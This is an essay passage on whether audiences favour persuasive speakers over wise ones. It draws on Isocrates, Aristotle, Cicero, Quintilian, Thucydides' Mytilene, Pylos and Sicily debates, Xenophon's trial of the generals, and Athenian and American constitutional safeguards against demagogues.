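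Isocrates has a more direct reason to expect eloquent people to be wise. He says that people take the power to speak well as the surest sign of a sound understanding (255), and that we use the same arguments to persuade others as we use when deliberating alone (256). The first remark only reports how audiences judge speakers, so the second has to support the expectation. It does so because someone who can find the objections to his own plan will be better prepared to answer them in public. But this applies only to the part of persuasion that consists in finding arguments, since a fine voice or a talent for making crowds angry does not help anyone deliberate.

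He also argues that training in rhetoric improves character, although he admits that no art can make depraved people just (274). A pupil who wants praise for his speeches will choose great and honourable subjects, and will become used to admirable examples by writing about them (276–277). This may be true of pupils who write grand essays on public affairs, but it is less convincing for those who want to win lawsuits.

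His most useful suggestion for listeners concerns reputation. Anyone who wants to persuade, he says, will try above all to establish an honourable name, because people more readily believe men of good repute, and a man's life carries more weight than his words (278). A reputation takes years to build in front of other people, so it should be harder to fake than a speech, which makes it what economists would call a costly signal.

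But Isocrates assumes too quickly that a man with a good reputation deserves it. By his own account, his reputation had misled a jury. He says he wrote the *Antidosis* after losing a lawsuit over who should pay for a warship, and that his opponent made no argument on the merits but attacked his cleverness, his wealth and the number of his pupils. Even an accurate reputation for honesty is weak evidence of competence, since an honourable man may know nothing about naval finance.

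In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle agrees that a speaker's character may be his most effective means of persuasion, but he says the speech itself should create this impression, not what people thought of the man beforehand (I.2). He is separating what a speaker can produce by skill from what already exists, such as witnesses and contracts. For listeners, Isocrates' evidence, the speaker's existing reputation, is better, because a dishonest man can practise showing good character in a speech.

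### Whether truth is easier to argue

Aristotle also thinks knowledge should help a speaker. He says that people have a sufficient natural instinct for the truth and usually reach it, and that what is true or better is practically always easier to prove and to believe (I.1). If judges reach the wrong decision, the speakers who had the better case and lost must be at fault. He therefore thinks honest people should learn rhetoric, including how to argue both sides, so that they can refute unfair arguments.

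In a simple model, training the wise in rhetoric helps listeners who cannot recognise wisdom. Suppose speaking skill varies normally with a standard deviation of 1, and being right adds half a standard deviation to a speaker's persuasiveness. Between two speakers with the same training, the one who is right wins about 64 per cent of the time. If only his opponent has been trained, and training adds a full standard deviation, he wins about 36 per cent of the time. Giving him the same training brings the figure back to 64 per cent, even though the audience has learned nothing.

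The argument depends on truth having that advantage, but Aristotle weakens the claim in the same chapter. He says that even the most exact knowledge does not make it easy to persuade some audiences, because arguing from knowledge means teaching, and some people cannot be taught. The speaker must then work from notions that everybody already has. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), Aristotle's orators generally argue from premises that their audience accepts, whether or not anyone has established that they are true. Truth will therefore be easier to argue if common beliefs are sound, but false beliefs can help a speaker mislead, as when listeners who believe that horses have the longest ears are sold a donkey as a horse.

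The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Aristotle as answering the charge that rhetoric is no art because it has no subject of its own. On this reading, rhetoric is like philosophical debate, which also covers every subject and still has a method, and it rests on an investigation of what persuades. That is a good answer to the *Gorgias* on whether rhetoric is an art, but a speaker can still use the method to persuade listeners of something false. Scholars have often found the optimistic first chapter of the *Rhetoric* hard to reconcile with the rest of the work. In that chapter Aristotle compares stirring a judge's anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, yet he later spends ten chapters on the emotions a speaker can arouse.

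Aristotle thinks some audiences are easier to mislead than others. Jurors, he says, decide other people's affairs, so they listen for their own satisfaction and surrender to the speakers. Members of an assembly decide matters vital to themselves and are well able to guard against irrelevant talk. A stake in the result plausibly makes people more attentive, but it protects them only if they can see what serves their interests. The children in the *Gorgias* choose the cook over the doctor even though their own health is at stake.

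### Separate teachers for thinking and speaking

Cicero, a Roman statesman and orator, believed that wisdom and eloquence had once belonged together. He wrote in *De Inventione*, a handbook from his youth, that wisdom without eloquence does too little for communities, while eloquence without wisdom usually does great harm and never any good (1.1). He described a time when people lived scattered like wild animals, until a great and wise man gathered them and persuaded them to live a settled life (1.2). Isocrates had already credited speech with the founding of cities. Quintilian, in the *Institutio Oratoria* (translated by Butler, 1920), later doubted that oratory began this way, because nomads without cities or laws also consider some people better speakers than others.

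Cicero's founder succeeds partly because he has no competitors. Rivals soon appear who have become skilled speakers through private lawsuits but neglected wisdom (1.3–4). When they speak, they seem equal or even superior to the wise, and both they and the crowd conclude that they are fit to govern. Cicero, who made his own career by speaking, makes almost the same objection as Plato.

In Cicero's dialogue *De Oratore* (55 BC), the orator Crassus explains how eloquence and wisdom came to be separated (3.56–61). He says the early Greeks called the combined power of thinking and speaking wisdom, and the same teachers taught both. Socrates then separated the two, although he was supremely eloquent himself. Since then, different teachers have taught thinking and speaking, which Crassus calls a divorce of the tongue from the heart.

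If he is right, schooling causes the divergence between eloquence and wisdom, and teaching them together could reduce it. But his history is doubtful. He lists Gorgias among the masters who combined the two, while the Gorgias of the *Meno* promised to teach only speaking. Athenians could therefore study speaking on its own, regardless of Socrates' influence.

Crassus chooses a philosophy for the orator by asking which school best suits a speaker, and says openly that he is not asking which is nearest to the truth (3.64). He praises the Stoics for calling eloquence a virtue and a form of wisdom, but rejects them because their dry and obscure manner would never move a crowd (3.65–66). So even in Cicero's ideal education, what the audience will listen to limits what the orator learns.

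Cicero concedes in *De Oratore* Book 1 that Rome had seen many men who could govern by their wisdom, but scarcely one tolerable orator in each age (1.8). A city that accepted only eloquent rulers would therefore have passed over most of the people able to govern it. This does not prove that knowledge and eloquence are found in different people, since the few orators might all have been among the wisest.

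Crassus warns that teaching eloquence to people without virtue puts weapons in the hands of madmen (3.55). A teacher can turn such pupils away, but another may accept them. Crassus later says he would prefer tongue-tied good sense to talkative folly, and he gives first prize to the learned orator, who combines good sense with eloquence (3.142). Most people would agree with this ranking, but a voter choosing between a halting speaker and a fluent one cannot apply it until he knows whether the halting one has any sense.

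### The good man skilled in speaking

Quintilian taught rhetoric in Rome and wrote his work on the orator's education around AD 95. He adopts the elder Cato's definition of an orator as "a good man, skilled in speaking", and adds that nobody can be an orator unless he is good (12.1). Some of his reasons concern the speaker's mind. He argues that anyone who chooses vice is a fool and that a fool will never master oratory. He also argues that if even hunting and managing an estate take too much time from study, greed and guilty schemes will leave no time for it. These arguments would show at most that eloquent villains are rare.

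Quintilian's critics pointed to Demosthenes and Cicero, whom everybody called orators although many attacked their characters. Quintilian defends both men, but he also says that, strictly speaking, not even Cicero reached perfection. The orator he has in mind may never yet have existed. Even if someone found a bad man of the highest eloquence, Quintilian would still refuse to call him an orator (12.1.23).

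Quintilian's rule that an orator must be a good man makes sense for teachers, who can withhold the title from skilled speakers likely to misuse their skill. It doesn't help audiences, who hear the same speech whatever he calls the speaker. The rule addresses who deserves to be called an orator and leaves open the original question of whom crowds follow.

Two of Quintilian's other claims concern listeners. He says a bad man often fails to win belief even when he tells the truth, which is Isocrates' point about reputation. He also quotes a scene from Virgil in which rioters fall silent at the sight of a statesman known for his virtue and service, so the statesman's record affects them before he speaks.

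Quintilian's other claim is that insincerity always betrays itself, because even the most eloquent man begins to stumble when his words contradict his thoughts (12.1.29). If this were true, listeners could reliably detect liars. But Quintilian also says that a good man may have to defend someone whose guilt is "as clear as day", and that he is still an orator when he does. His example is the Roman statesman Fabricius, who supported Rufinus for high office in wartime despite thinking him a thief. Fabricius said he would rather be robbed by a fellow citizen than sold as a slave by the enemy. An advocate who pleads the innocence of a man he knows to be guilty is contradicting his own thoughts, so either he stumbles too or an eloquent speaker can hide insincerity. Detecting insincerity also wouldn't reveal who knows the subject, since Socrates' donkey-seller believes everything he says about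 the animal.

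## Persuasive speakers in Thucydides' Athens

Plato and his successors argued mostly about imagined audiences. Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* is the fullest source on a real one. Athens fought the war against Sparta from 431 to 404 BC, and Thucydides served as an Athenian general until the city exiled him for failing to save the colony of Amphipolis from the Spartans. He gives long accounts of three debates in the assembly. References such as 3.38 give the book and chapter.

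### Mytilene, 427 BC

Mytilene, the chief city on the island of Lesbos, was one of the last Athenian allies to keep its own fleet. It revolted in 428, and Athens blockaded it by land and sea until it surrendered the following year. Thucydides says the Athenians were furious that a favoured ally had turned on them and that a Spartan fleet had dared to come to its aid. The Athenians voted to kill every man in the city and enslave the women and children, and sent a galley with the order to Paches, their general there. By the next morning many thought the decree horribly cruel, and the authorities agreed to a second debate.

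Cleon, who had proposed the decree, defended it. He told the citizens that they went to speeches as people go to a show (3.38). He said they judged whether a plan would work by how cleverly its supporters spoke, and trusted a clever critic over what they had seen for themselves. He called them "more like the audience of a rhetorician than the council of a city", and said that anyone who now spoke up for Mytilene must either be very confident in his rhetoric or have taken a bribe.

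Cleon argues here that audiences choose persuasive speakers over knowledgeable ones, although Thucydides calls him the most influential man with the common people at the time. His speech is full of paradoxes and balanced phrases, and warning an audience about rhetoric is itself a good rhetorical move. A listener who took the warning seriously had as much reason to distrust Cleon as to distrust his opponent.

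That opponent was Diodotus, who appears nowhere else in the *History*. He answered that charges of bribery hurt the city because they frightened advisers into silence and led citizens to refuse good advice from anyone who might profit by it. Honest advice had become as suspect as bad advice, so the best adviser had to lie to be believed, just as a man proposing something monstrous did (3.43). He also complained that speakers were held accountable for their advice but voters were not, and thought people would judge more calmly if both suffered equally for a mistake.

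If Diodotus is right, suspicion is a poor defence against persuasive speakers. When an audience discounts everything it hears, honest speakers gain nothing by being frank and start to use the same tricks as dishonest ones, so frankness no longer helps listeners tell them apart. His remark also casts doubt on his own speech. He says he cares only about Athens' interests and rejects pity as firmly as Cleon does, though the Athenians had reopened the question largely out of pity. He may have meant it, or he may have thought this audience would accept only a hard-headed argument from a man Cleon had just accused of corruption.

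The two men disagreed about deterrence. Cleon argued that allies would revolt on any pretext if the punishment for failure was light. Diodotus replied that no penalty stops rebels, because they always expect to win. He added that a city certain of massacre would hold out as long as it could, so Athens would have to pay for a long siege and would then collect no revenue from the ruined city.

Neither man claimed special knowledge of Lesbos, and both distorted the facts. Cleon said that the whole population had joined the attack on Athens, while Diodotus said that the common people had voluntarily surrendered the town as soon as they had weapons. In Thucydides' own account (3.27–28), the people turned on their leaders once they were armed, demanded a share of the remaining food, and threatened to make terms with Athens if they did not get it. The leaders then surrendered. This account is closer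 to Diodotus' version, though hunger explains the people's actions better than loyalty to Athens does.

Diodotus narrowly won the show of hands. A second galley left about a day after the first, and its crew ate at their oars and slept in turns. It arrived just after Paches had read the original order. Diodotus had also asked for a calm trial of the men Paches had sent to Athens as ringleaders, but Cleon got his way on this, and on his motion the Athenians executed them all, slightly more than a thousand people.

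The two votes come close to a natural experiment. Diodotus had also opposed Cleon on the first day, before much the same audience, and lost. Since the speakers did not change, their relative skill cannot explain the reversal. The most likely reason is that the citizens' anger had cooled. Thucydides says most of them already wanted the matter reopened before anyone spoke, yet the vote was nearly even, so Cleon's speech may have won some of them back. A small effect was enough to decide a vote that close. If 6,000 people voted and Diodotus won by 100, the city would have been destroyed if 51 of his supporters had voted with Cleon instead.

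It is harder to say whether the assembly chose the better policy. When another ally, Scione, revolted in 423, the Athenians voted at once for the penalty Cleon favored, and the town held out for about two years, as Diodotus would have predicted. But one siege is weak evidence, and sparing most of the Mytilenians did not prevent later revolts.

### Pylos, 425 BC

Two years after the debate on Mytilene, Cleon received a command he seems to have been trying to avoid. The Athenian general Demosthenes (not the later orator) had fortified Pylos, on the coast of Spartan territory. Sparta put some 420 soldiers on the neighbouring island of Sphacteria, and the Athenian fleet cut them off.

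Nikolaidis (2021) recounts in *Revisiting the Pylos Episode and Thucydides' 'Bias' Against Cleon* that Sparta offered peace in early June. Cleon encouraged the assembly to demand much more, and when the envoys asked to negotiate in private, he accused them of duplicity. They gave up and went home. By July the Athenians at Pylos were short of food and water, and the citizens regretted refusing the offer and blamed Cleon.

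Cleon first told the assembly that the reports from Pylos were false. When others challenged him to go and see, he said that if the citizens believed the reports, they should stop wasting time and send a force. He pointed at Nicias, a general and an enemy of his, and said that capturing the Spartans would be easy if the generals were men, and that he would have done it himself.

Nicias then offered him the command. Thucydides says that Cleon thought this was a bluff and drew back in fright when he found that Nicias meant it (4.28). The more he tried to get out of it, the louder the crowd shouted for him to sail. He finally promised to capture or kill the Spartans within twenty days, without taking any Athenian soldiers from the city. The assembly laughed, but according to Thucydides, sensible men consoled themselves that they would either capture the Spartans or, as they rather hoped, be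 rid of Cleon.

Cleon kept his promise. He brought 292 prisoners back to Athens, and the Athenians stopped Sparta's invasions by threatening to kill the prisoners. Thucydides records this but still calls the promise mad (4.39).

How mad Cleon's boast was depends on what he knew. Thucydides reports that Cleon chose Demosthenes as his colleague because he had heard that Demosthenes was already planning a landing on the island (4.29). Cleon also asked for archers and other light troops, who could attack heavy infantry from a distance on rough ground. Nikolaidis suspects that Cleon only pretended to doubt the reports from Pylos. If Cleon knew of the plan before the debate, his boast was less reckless than it sounded. If he heard of it afterwards, he was lucky, though he had the sense to rely on an expert.

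Pylos fits Plato's argument poorly, because Athens got one of its best results of the war after Cleon, a popular speaker, replaced Nicias, an experienced general. But it is also a poor example of persuasion, because the citizens laughed at Cleon's promise and held him to it without finding it convincing. Nicias, despite his experience, gave up an important command to a man he thought unfit for it.

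After the victory at Pylos, Cleon persuaded the Athenians in 422 to send him north with an army. He recaptured the towns of Torone and Galepsus but lost a battle at Amphipolis, where he and about 600 other Athenians died, compared with seven men on the other side (5.11). If the citizens trusted him because of Pylos, they were relying on his track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best kind of evidence a novice has. Their mistake was to credit Cleon with a victory that Demosthenes had largely planned.

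### Sicily, 415 BC

Egesta, a city in western Sicily, asked Athens for help against its neighbour Selinus and promised to pay for it. Thucydides says that most Athenians did not know how large Sicily was or how many people lived there, and did not realise that they were starting a war almost as big as the one against Sparta and its allies (6.1).

The Athenians did try to check that Egesta could pay. The assembly sent envoys, who returned with sixty talents of silver (a month's pay for sixty ships) and reported that there was plenty more in the temples and the treasury (6.8). According to Thucydides, the Egestaeans had tricked them (6.46). In a temple at Eryx, they showed the envoys silver bowls, ladles and incense burners that looked far more valuable than they were. They also invited the ships' crews to dinner at one house after another, using gold and silver cups collected from all over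 the city and borrowed from neighbouring cities. The sailors went home talking about the riches they had seen. When the fleet arrived, Egesta could produce only thirty more talents.

The assembly had therefore sent people to look as well as listening to speeches, but a display deceived them. Staging it took more trouble than telling a lie, but borrowing some cups was still very little trouble for a city that wanted an Athenian fleet.

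The assembly voted to send sixty ships under Nicias, Alcibiades and a third general, Lamachus. Five days later it met again to discuss equipment, and Nicias, whom the citizens had appointed against his will, tried to reopen the question of whether to send the expedition. He argued that Athens would be leaving enemies behind at home, and that Sicily was too distant and populous to hold even if Athens conquered it. He also accused Alcibiades of wanting the command for his own benefit. Thucydides has him ask the official in charge to put the expedition to a second vote and so become "the physician of your misguided city" (6.14).

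Alcibiades was a rich young aristocrat who had entered seven chariots at the Olympic games and come first, second and fourth. He told the assembly that such displays made Athens look powerful. He also said that the Sicilian cities had mixed and quarrelsome populations that would come over to Athens one by one, and that an empire that stopped growing would decline. Thucydides says that Alcibiades wanted to thwart Nicias, and hoped to gain wealth and reputation by conquering Sicily and then Carthage (6.15).

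Nicias saw that he was losing the debate, so he spoke a second time and described the huge force the citizens would need. He hoped to deter them by the extravagance of his estimates, as Thucydides puts it (6.19), or at least to sail in safety if he had to go.

The citizens thought Nicias's advice was excellent. The older men reasoned that nothing could go badly wrong with so large a force (6.24). The younger ones wanted to see distant places, and ordinary soldiers looked forward to steady pay. The few who disagreed kept quiet for fear of seeming unpatriotic. When someone demanded figures, Nicias said at least a hundred galleys and 5,000 heavy infantry, and the assembly gave the generals full powers to raise them.

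Unlike the jury that howls at Plato's doctor, the assembly respected Nicias' knowledge. It believed his estimate of the forces required but drew the opposite conclusion from the one he wanted. He had stopped telling the citizens directly that the expedition was a mistake and tried to manipulate them into abandoning it. Diodotus had said that good advisers must deceive the people, but this is dangerous when the adviser misjudges his listeners. Nicias' attempt raised the force from sixty ships to a hundred, which greatly increased what Athens could lose.

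Alcibiades does not match Plato's cook either, because Thucydides thought he managed the war extremely well, though he was wrong about how easily Sicily would fall. Thucydides says the Athenians helped ruin their city by giving his command to others because his private life alarmed them (6.15). Soon after the fleet arrived in Sicily, his enemies at home persuaded the city to recall him on a charge of sacrilege, and he fled to Sparta. Lamachus died in battle the next year, which left Nicias, who had never wanted to go, in charge. Even with a second Athenian force, Nicias could not save the army, and in 413 at least 7,000 survivors became prisoners.

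### Pericles and his successors

Thucydides gives his general explanation of such mistakes much earlier in the work, where he mentions the death of Pericles in 429 (2.65). He says that Pericles could contradict the people because they respected his ability and knew that he did not take bribes, so he led them and did not have to follow them. His successors were more evenly matched, and in competing for first place they let the people's whims decide policy.

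On this account, leaders flatter because they have rivals. Cicero's founder of civilisation, like Pericles, had no competitors. If competition is the cause, educating politicians would not stop the flattery, since one who knew as much as Pericles but refused to flatter could still lose to one who was willing.

In a speech in Thucydides, Pericles claims to be second to nobody in knowing the right policy and explaining it (2.60). He adds that a man who knows the right policy but cannot explain it might as well not know it, and that he must also love his city and resist bribes. Pericles thus separates qualities that Plato's comparison with the doctor tends to combine. Plato would have denied that Pericles knew the right policy, since he blamed him for feeding the city's appetites. But if Thucydides judged Pericles correctly, the Athenians found a leader with all four qualities and kept him for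 many years. They fined him when the war went badly in 430, but soon elected him general again.

Thucydides lists the Sicilian expedition among the blunders of the later leaders, but he says it failed less because the Athenians misjudged the enemy than because the people at home, busy quarrelling over the leadership, made bad decisions afterwards and did not properly support the army. This is hard to reconcile with his emphasis in Book 6 on the voters' ignorance, and with Book 7, where Athens sends a second force with some 5,000 heavy infantry. The remark makes most sense if he was thinking mainly of the recall of Alcibiades. If he is right, the vote of 415 is a weaker example of an assembly talking itself into disaster than it first appears, because the expedition might still have succeeded.

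When news of the defeat reached Athens, people at first refused to believe even soldiers who had escaped from it (8.1). Then, as though they had not voted for the expedition themselves, they turned on the orators who had promoted it and the soothsayers who had encouraged them. Diodotus had complained about this habit. But the citizens did learn something from the defeat. They cut spending, built new ships and appointed a board of older men to advise them, and Athens fought on for another nine years.

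### The trial of the generals, 406 BC

Thucydides' narrative breaks off in 411. Xenophon continued it in *Hellenica* and described one of the assembly's most notorious decisions, which followed a naval victory over Sparta near the Arginusae islands. He writes that Athens lost twenty-five ships with nearly all their crews, and the enemy about seventy. The generals ordered two ship-captains, Theramenes and Thrasybulus, to take forty-seven ships and rescue the men on the wrecks, while the rest of the fleet was to go after another Spartan force, but Xenophon says a storm prevented both.

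According to Xenophon, the people removed the generals from office, and six of the eight who had fought in the battle came home. Theramenes, who might have had to answer for the failed rescue himself, accused the generals of abandoning the crews. They blamed the storm and produced the ships' pilots as witnesses. They were close to winning the assembly over when it became too dark to count hands, and the meeting broke up.

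A family festival took place before the next meeting, and Xenophon says that Theramenes' supporters arranged for men to attend the assembly with shaved heads and black clothes, posing as relatives of the dead. A politician called Callixeinus then proposed a single vote on all the generals, with no further defence. One man told the assembly that he had survived by clinging to a flour tub, and that the drowning men had asked him to denounce the generals. When a citizen named Euryptolemus objected that the proposal was illegal, the crowd shouted that it would be monstrous to stop the people from doing what they wanted. Some of the presiding officials refused to put the motion to a vote, but all of them except Socrates gave way when they were threatened.

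In the speech that Xenophon reports, Euryptolemus asked for separate trials so that the citizens could punish the guilty in full knowledge of the facts and not discover later that they had done wrong. The first show of hands favoured his proposal, but someone objected and a second went against it. The assembly condemned all eight generals, and Athens executed the six who were present. The Athenians soon regretted it and voted to prosecute the men who had deceived them, including Callixeinus (1.7.35).

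The voters in this case knew that the accused generals could command a fleet, because the generals had just won a major battle. Ignorance of the generals' skill therefore cannot explain the voters' mistake. The case also counts against Plato's theory that speakers win by giving pleasure. Callixeinus appealed to the citizens' grief and anger and offered them nothing pleasant, except perhaps revenge. At the first meeting, the pilots, who had been at sea in the storm, nearly settled the matter in the generals' favor. With another hour of daylight, the generals might well have lived. Sparta captured almost the whole Athenian fleet the following year and won the war, although nobody can know whether the dead generals would have prevented it.

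Historians have often read Xenophon's account of the generals' execution as a portrait of the people behaving like a tyrant. Sano's *O povo arrependido* ("The Remorseful People") questions that reading, and the Athenians' later regret complicates it. The same assembly changed its mind about Mytilene, and this saved thousands of lives because the original order took days to arrive, but the generals died before anyone could reconsider. After the war, Athens changed its procedures to make hasty decisions harder.

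### How far to trust the witnesses

Thucydides says that he heard some of the speeches himself and learned about the rest from others, but that nobody could remember them word for word (1.22). He therefore made each speaker say what he thought the occasion called for, while keeping as close as possible to the general sense of what was really said. Much of Cleon's attack on the citizens as spectators may thus be Thucydides' own work. Cleon's debate with Diodotus about the use and abuse of rhetoric is also suspiciously neat for a meeting that had to decide whether to execute the men of Mytilene. Thucydides was in exile during the Sicilian debate, so he had to depend on other people's reports of it.

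Scholars disagree about Thucydides' treatment of Cleon. Nikolaidis quotes Simon Hornblower, who calls the Pylos debate one of the least objective parts of the work, and Mabel Lang, who thinks it absurd to imagine Cleon confiding his plans to Thucydides. Nikolaidis replies that Cleon changed his position in public, so anyone there could have worked out why. This is convincing for Cleon's shifts in the debate, but less so for Thucydides' claim that Cleon was frightened or his account of what the "sensible men" privately hoped. Thucydides does, however, report that Cleon kept his promise.

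Other sources suggest that Thucydides made the crowd look easier to lead than it was. Nikolaidis cites a fragment of the historian Philochorus in which the assembly splits over Cleon's advice to reject peace before the supporters of war prevail. In a comedy by Aristophanes from 421, the goddess Peace arrives after Pylos with a basket of treaties, and the assembly votes her down three times. Scholars disagree about which Spartan offers Aristophanes had in mind, but citizens who voted several times had probably heard arguments on both sides.

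A more serious difficulty is that the historians chose these cases, and nobody wrote a dramatic account of the meetings at which citizens took competent advice on matters such as harbour repairs. In the fourth century the assembly held forty regular meetings a year. If it met as often during the war, it held over a thousand meetings in twenty-seven years, most of them with several items to decide. If it made 3,000 decisions in all, a 2 per cent rate of disaster would mean 60 disasters, and a 20 per cent rate would mean 600. Either number would have given Thucydides and Xenophon plenty to choose from.

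### The case for the Athenian system

The best-known defence of the popular leaders is Finley's *Athenian Demagogues* (1962). Finley uses the word "demagogue" neutrally, for Pericles as much as for Cleon, and argues, as Jordović later did, that Athenian democracy could not have worked without such men. He thinks historians should judge each leader by what he achieved, whatever his manners or methods.

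Finley's argument is a good corrective to ancient writers who disliked Cleon partly because he shouted. Judged by results, Cleon did better than the respectable Nicias, since he captured the Spartans at Pylos while Nicias presided over the loss of an army. But even if Athens needed persuasive leaders, it still matters how well it chose among them. Finley's standard also requires us to know how much the leader contributed to a result, which was unclear at Pylos.

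Ober (2008), in *Democracy and Knowledge*, avoids relying on hand-picked episodes by comparing Athens' performance over centuries with that of other Greek cities, of which there were about a thousand. His measures include territory, fame, public building, international activity and how widely a city's coins circulated, according to *A More Perfect Monument*, The New Republic's review of the book. He concludes that Athens was the most successful Greek city and that its democratic institutions help to explain why.

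*Democracy and Knowledge* attributes Athens' success to its ability to find and use knowledge scattered among its citizens. Besides technical skill, a city needs what the book calls social knowledge, which includes knowing who is expert in what. Athenians acquired it by serving on councils and boards with men from other districts, who might be potters, farmers or sailors. Most offices changed hands every year, which wasted some experience but spread the rest widely. When Athens set up a naval station in 325/4 BC, the decree named fourteen officials or bodies with a part in the work.

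Ober also denies that there is a single expertise in leadership. He argues that a city needs many kinds of expertise and some way of applying the right ones to each question. If so, Plato's doctor has no exact counterpart in politics, and the assembly's task is closer to choosing a shipwright, which Plato conceded it could do. A man who had spent a year on the council with a grain merchant would have some idea whether a speaker on the grain supply understood the subject. This weakens the hidden-knowledge premise for routine decisions. Such experience would have helped much less in 415, when few Athenians knew anything about Sicily.

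Ober's comparison leaves room for other explanations of Athens' success. Athens had roughly twenty times as many citizens as an average Greek city, and for much of the fifth century it collected tribute from an empire, so it might have outperformed most of its rivals under any tolerable government. Ober replies that resources alone do not produce success, and that Athens resembled other cities in climate, culture and much else. But there is no other democracy of the same size to compare it with. Even if he is right about the system as a whole, the councils and boards may have compensated for an assembly that was often too easily impressed by speakers.

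As Ober notes in *Political Dissent in Democratic Athens*, intellectuals who assumed that ordinary men could not govern had to explain why Athenian democracy lasted so long. Athenians had also lived under oligarchs, who seized power in 411 and again, with Spartan support, in 404. The second group, known as the Thirty, killed about 1,500 people in less than a year, more than the assembly had executed after Mytilene. Their leader, Critias, was an accomplished writer and speaker, a former companion of Socrates and a relative of Plato.

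## Constitutional defences against demagogues

When the Athenians restored their democracy in 403 BC, after the fall of the Thirty, they kept the assembly but limited what a persuasive speaker could win from it in one meeting. Later constitution-makers have tried many devices for the same purpose. Almost all of these give the decision to a different audience, slow it down, or restrict what the winner can do, rather than make speakers wiser.

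### Aristotle on laws and decrees

Aristotle spent more than thirty years in Athens under the restored democracy. As Maffi explains, he classifies democracies by how many people take part and by whether the government keeps to the laws. A law is a standing general rule, and a decree is the assembly's decision on a particular matter. In one kind of democracy, decrees override laws, and Aristotle compares these decrees to a tyrant's edicts (*Politics* 1292a). Demagogues bring this about by referring every question to the people, so that the people control everything and the demagogues control the people's opinions.

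On this account, the harm that demagogues do depends on the rules as well as the audience. A city of gullible citizens might suffer little if their votes could not affect anyone's property or overturn a court's verdict. But Aristotle also blames demagogues for putting decrees above the laws, so these limits work only if demagogues cannot override them.

Aristotle thinks demagogues usually destroy democracies by uniting the rich against them (1304b–1305a). At Megara they exiled notables to confiscate their property, until there were enough exiles to return, defeat the people in battle and set up an oligarchy. In earlier times, he says, demagogues were also generals, and most of the old tyrants began as demagogues. By his day rhetoric had advanced so far that orators led the people, but their ignorance of war kept nearly all of them from seizing power. This ignorance gave some protection against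 tyranny, although Plato considered eloquence without knowledge dangerous and such orators might still give bad advice for years.

Aristotle also argues that when the whole people elects magistrates, ambitious men flatter voters until the people stand above the laws. As a remedy, he proposes that each tribe (a division of the citizen body, of which Athens had ten) elect magistrates separately. He does not explain why this would work. One possible reason is that people in a smaller group are more likely to know a candidate personally.

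### Athenian safeguards

The oldest Athenian device was ostracism, which the city first used in 487 BC. Once a year the assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism. If it agreed, citizens met about two months later and each handed in a piece of broken pottery with a name scratched on it. If at least 6,000 took part, the man with the most votes had to leave Athens for ten years, though he kept his property and his citizenship. Nobody brought a charge or made a defence. Voters had to judge only whether a leader had become too powerful, not whether he was wise, so ostracism limited the harm from a bad choice without requiring any knowledge of government.

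Ostracism's weakness was that a leader was safe as long as most people liked him. In about 443 BC the Athenians ostracised Pericles' chief opponent, Thucydides (not the historian). If the historian was right that rivalry makes leaders flatter the people, this may have made Pericles a better leader, but it also removed the man best placed to criticise him. Organised groups could also manipulate the vote. Archaeologists found about 190 sherds in a well, all bearing the name of Themistocles but written in only fourteen hands. Athens held its last ostracism in about 416. According to Plutarch, Nicias and Alcibiades each feared being ostracised, so they combined their supporters and had a lesser politician, Hyperbolus, sent away instead.

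By 415 BC any Athenian citizen could suspend a decree by swearing to prosecute its proposer for making an unlawful proposal. At least 500 jurors, chosen by lot from citizens over thirty who had sworn an oath, then heard both sides and voted in secret. If they convicted, the decree lapsed and the proposer paid a fine, which could ruin him. After three convictions he could make no more proposals. The procedure addressed the risk that audiences choose persuasive speakers over knowledgeable ones, because a second audience reconsidered what the first had applauded. It also made reckless proposals riskier for the speaker.

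The oligarchs of 411 suspended these prosecutions before taking power, which suggests that they saw them as an obstacle. But the safeguard failed in the generals' case in 406, when the citizens who tried to use it against Callixeinus withdrew because the crowd wanted to try them along with the generals. In calmer times, politicians came to use these prosecutions routinely against each other, and one of them, Aristophon, boasted that he had been acquitted seventy-five times.

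The most famous case shows another limitation. Ctesiphon had proposed a gold crown for Demosthenes, and in 330 BC Aeschines, a rival orator, prosecuted Ctesiphon for it. Many scholars think Aeschines had a strong legal case, since the law forbade crowning an official before he had submitted his accounts. Demosthenes spent most of his reply defending his own career, in what many readers consider the greatest speech of antiquity. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes and left Athens. The jurors were supposed to decide a question of law, but they probably voted on which man had served the city better.

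After 403, no decree could override a law. The assembly could vote to reopen a law, but a board of several hundred sworn citizens then decided whether to change it. The assembly also elected advocates to defend the existing law, so the board heard the case against a change even if no politician wanted to argue it. But these rules would not have helped the silent opponents of the Sicilian expedition, because Athens still decided questions of war and peace by decree.

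Athens also examined its officials. Before a man took office, examiners asked about his parents, taxes, military service and family tombs, but did not test his skill. At the end of his term he had to submit accounts, and any citizen could accuse him of misconduct. This final review gave voters something like the track record that Goldman recommends, but it missed many of the most influential men, because leading speakers often held no office.

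Under a separate charge, a citizen could prosecute a speaker for beating his parents, deserting in battle, prostituting himself or squandering his inheritance, and a conviction barred the speaker from the platform. People can check such facts without knowing anything about government, which partly answers the hidden-knowledge premise, but a man who looks after his inheritance may still know nothing about grain supplies. Aeschines used this procedure to silence Timarchus, who was preparing to prosecute him for misconduct on an embassy.

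### Large republics and small assemblies

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers, 85 essays, in 1787–88 to win support for the proposed US Constitution. In the first, Hamilton warns that most men who overturned republics began by courting the people, "commencing demagogues, and ending tyrants". His warning is itself rhetorical, like Cleon's attack on clever speakers, because he is using it against opponents of the Constitution.

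In Federalist no. 10, Madison's main remedy is a large republic governed by elected representatives. He hopes that these representatives will "refine and enlarge the public views", though he admits that corrupt candidates may win by intrigue and then betray the voters. He expects a large republic to choose better representatives because it has more fit candidates for each seat, and because a candidate who needs many votes will find it harder to win by "vicious arts".

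More candidates help only if voters can recognise the fit ones. In the earlier example, where voters pick the best speaker, a larger field improves the result if *r* is positive and worsens it if *r* is negative. Madison therefore has to assume either that eloquent candidates tend to be more knowledgeable or that voters judge by something better than eloquence.

Madison's argument that large districts hinder the "vicious arts" of electioneering conflicts with Aristotle's advice to elect magistrates in smaller groups. Each is right about some methods of winning votes. A candidate can afford to buy drinks for every voter in a village but not in a large district, whereas a speech costs little more to deliver to a larger audience, especially once newspapers and broadcasters carry it. A large district therefore protects better against bribery than against rhetoric, and its voters are less likely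 to know the candidate.

Madison adds that a factious leader might "kindle a flame" in one state but could not spread it to the others. This would limit the harm a demagogue could do, but it would not stop people from following him. The argument was more plausible when news travelled slowly.

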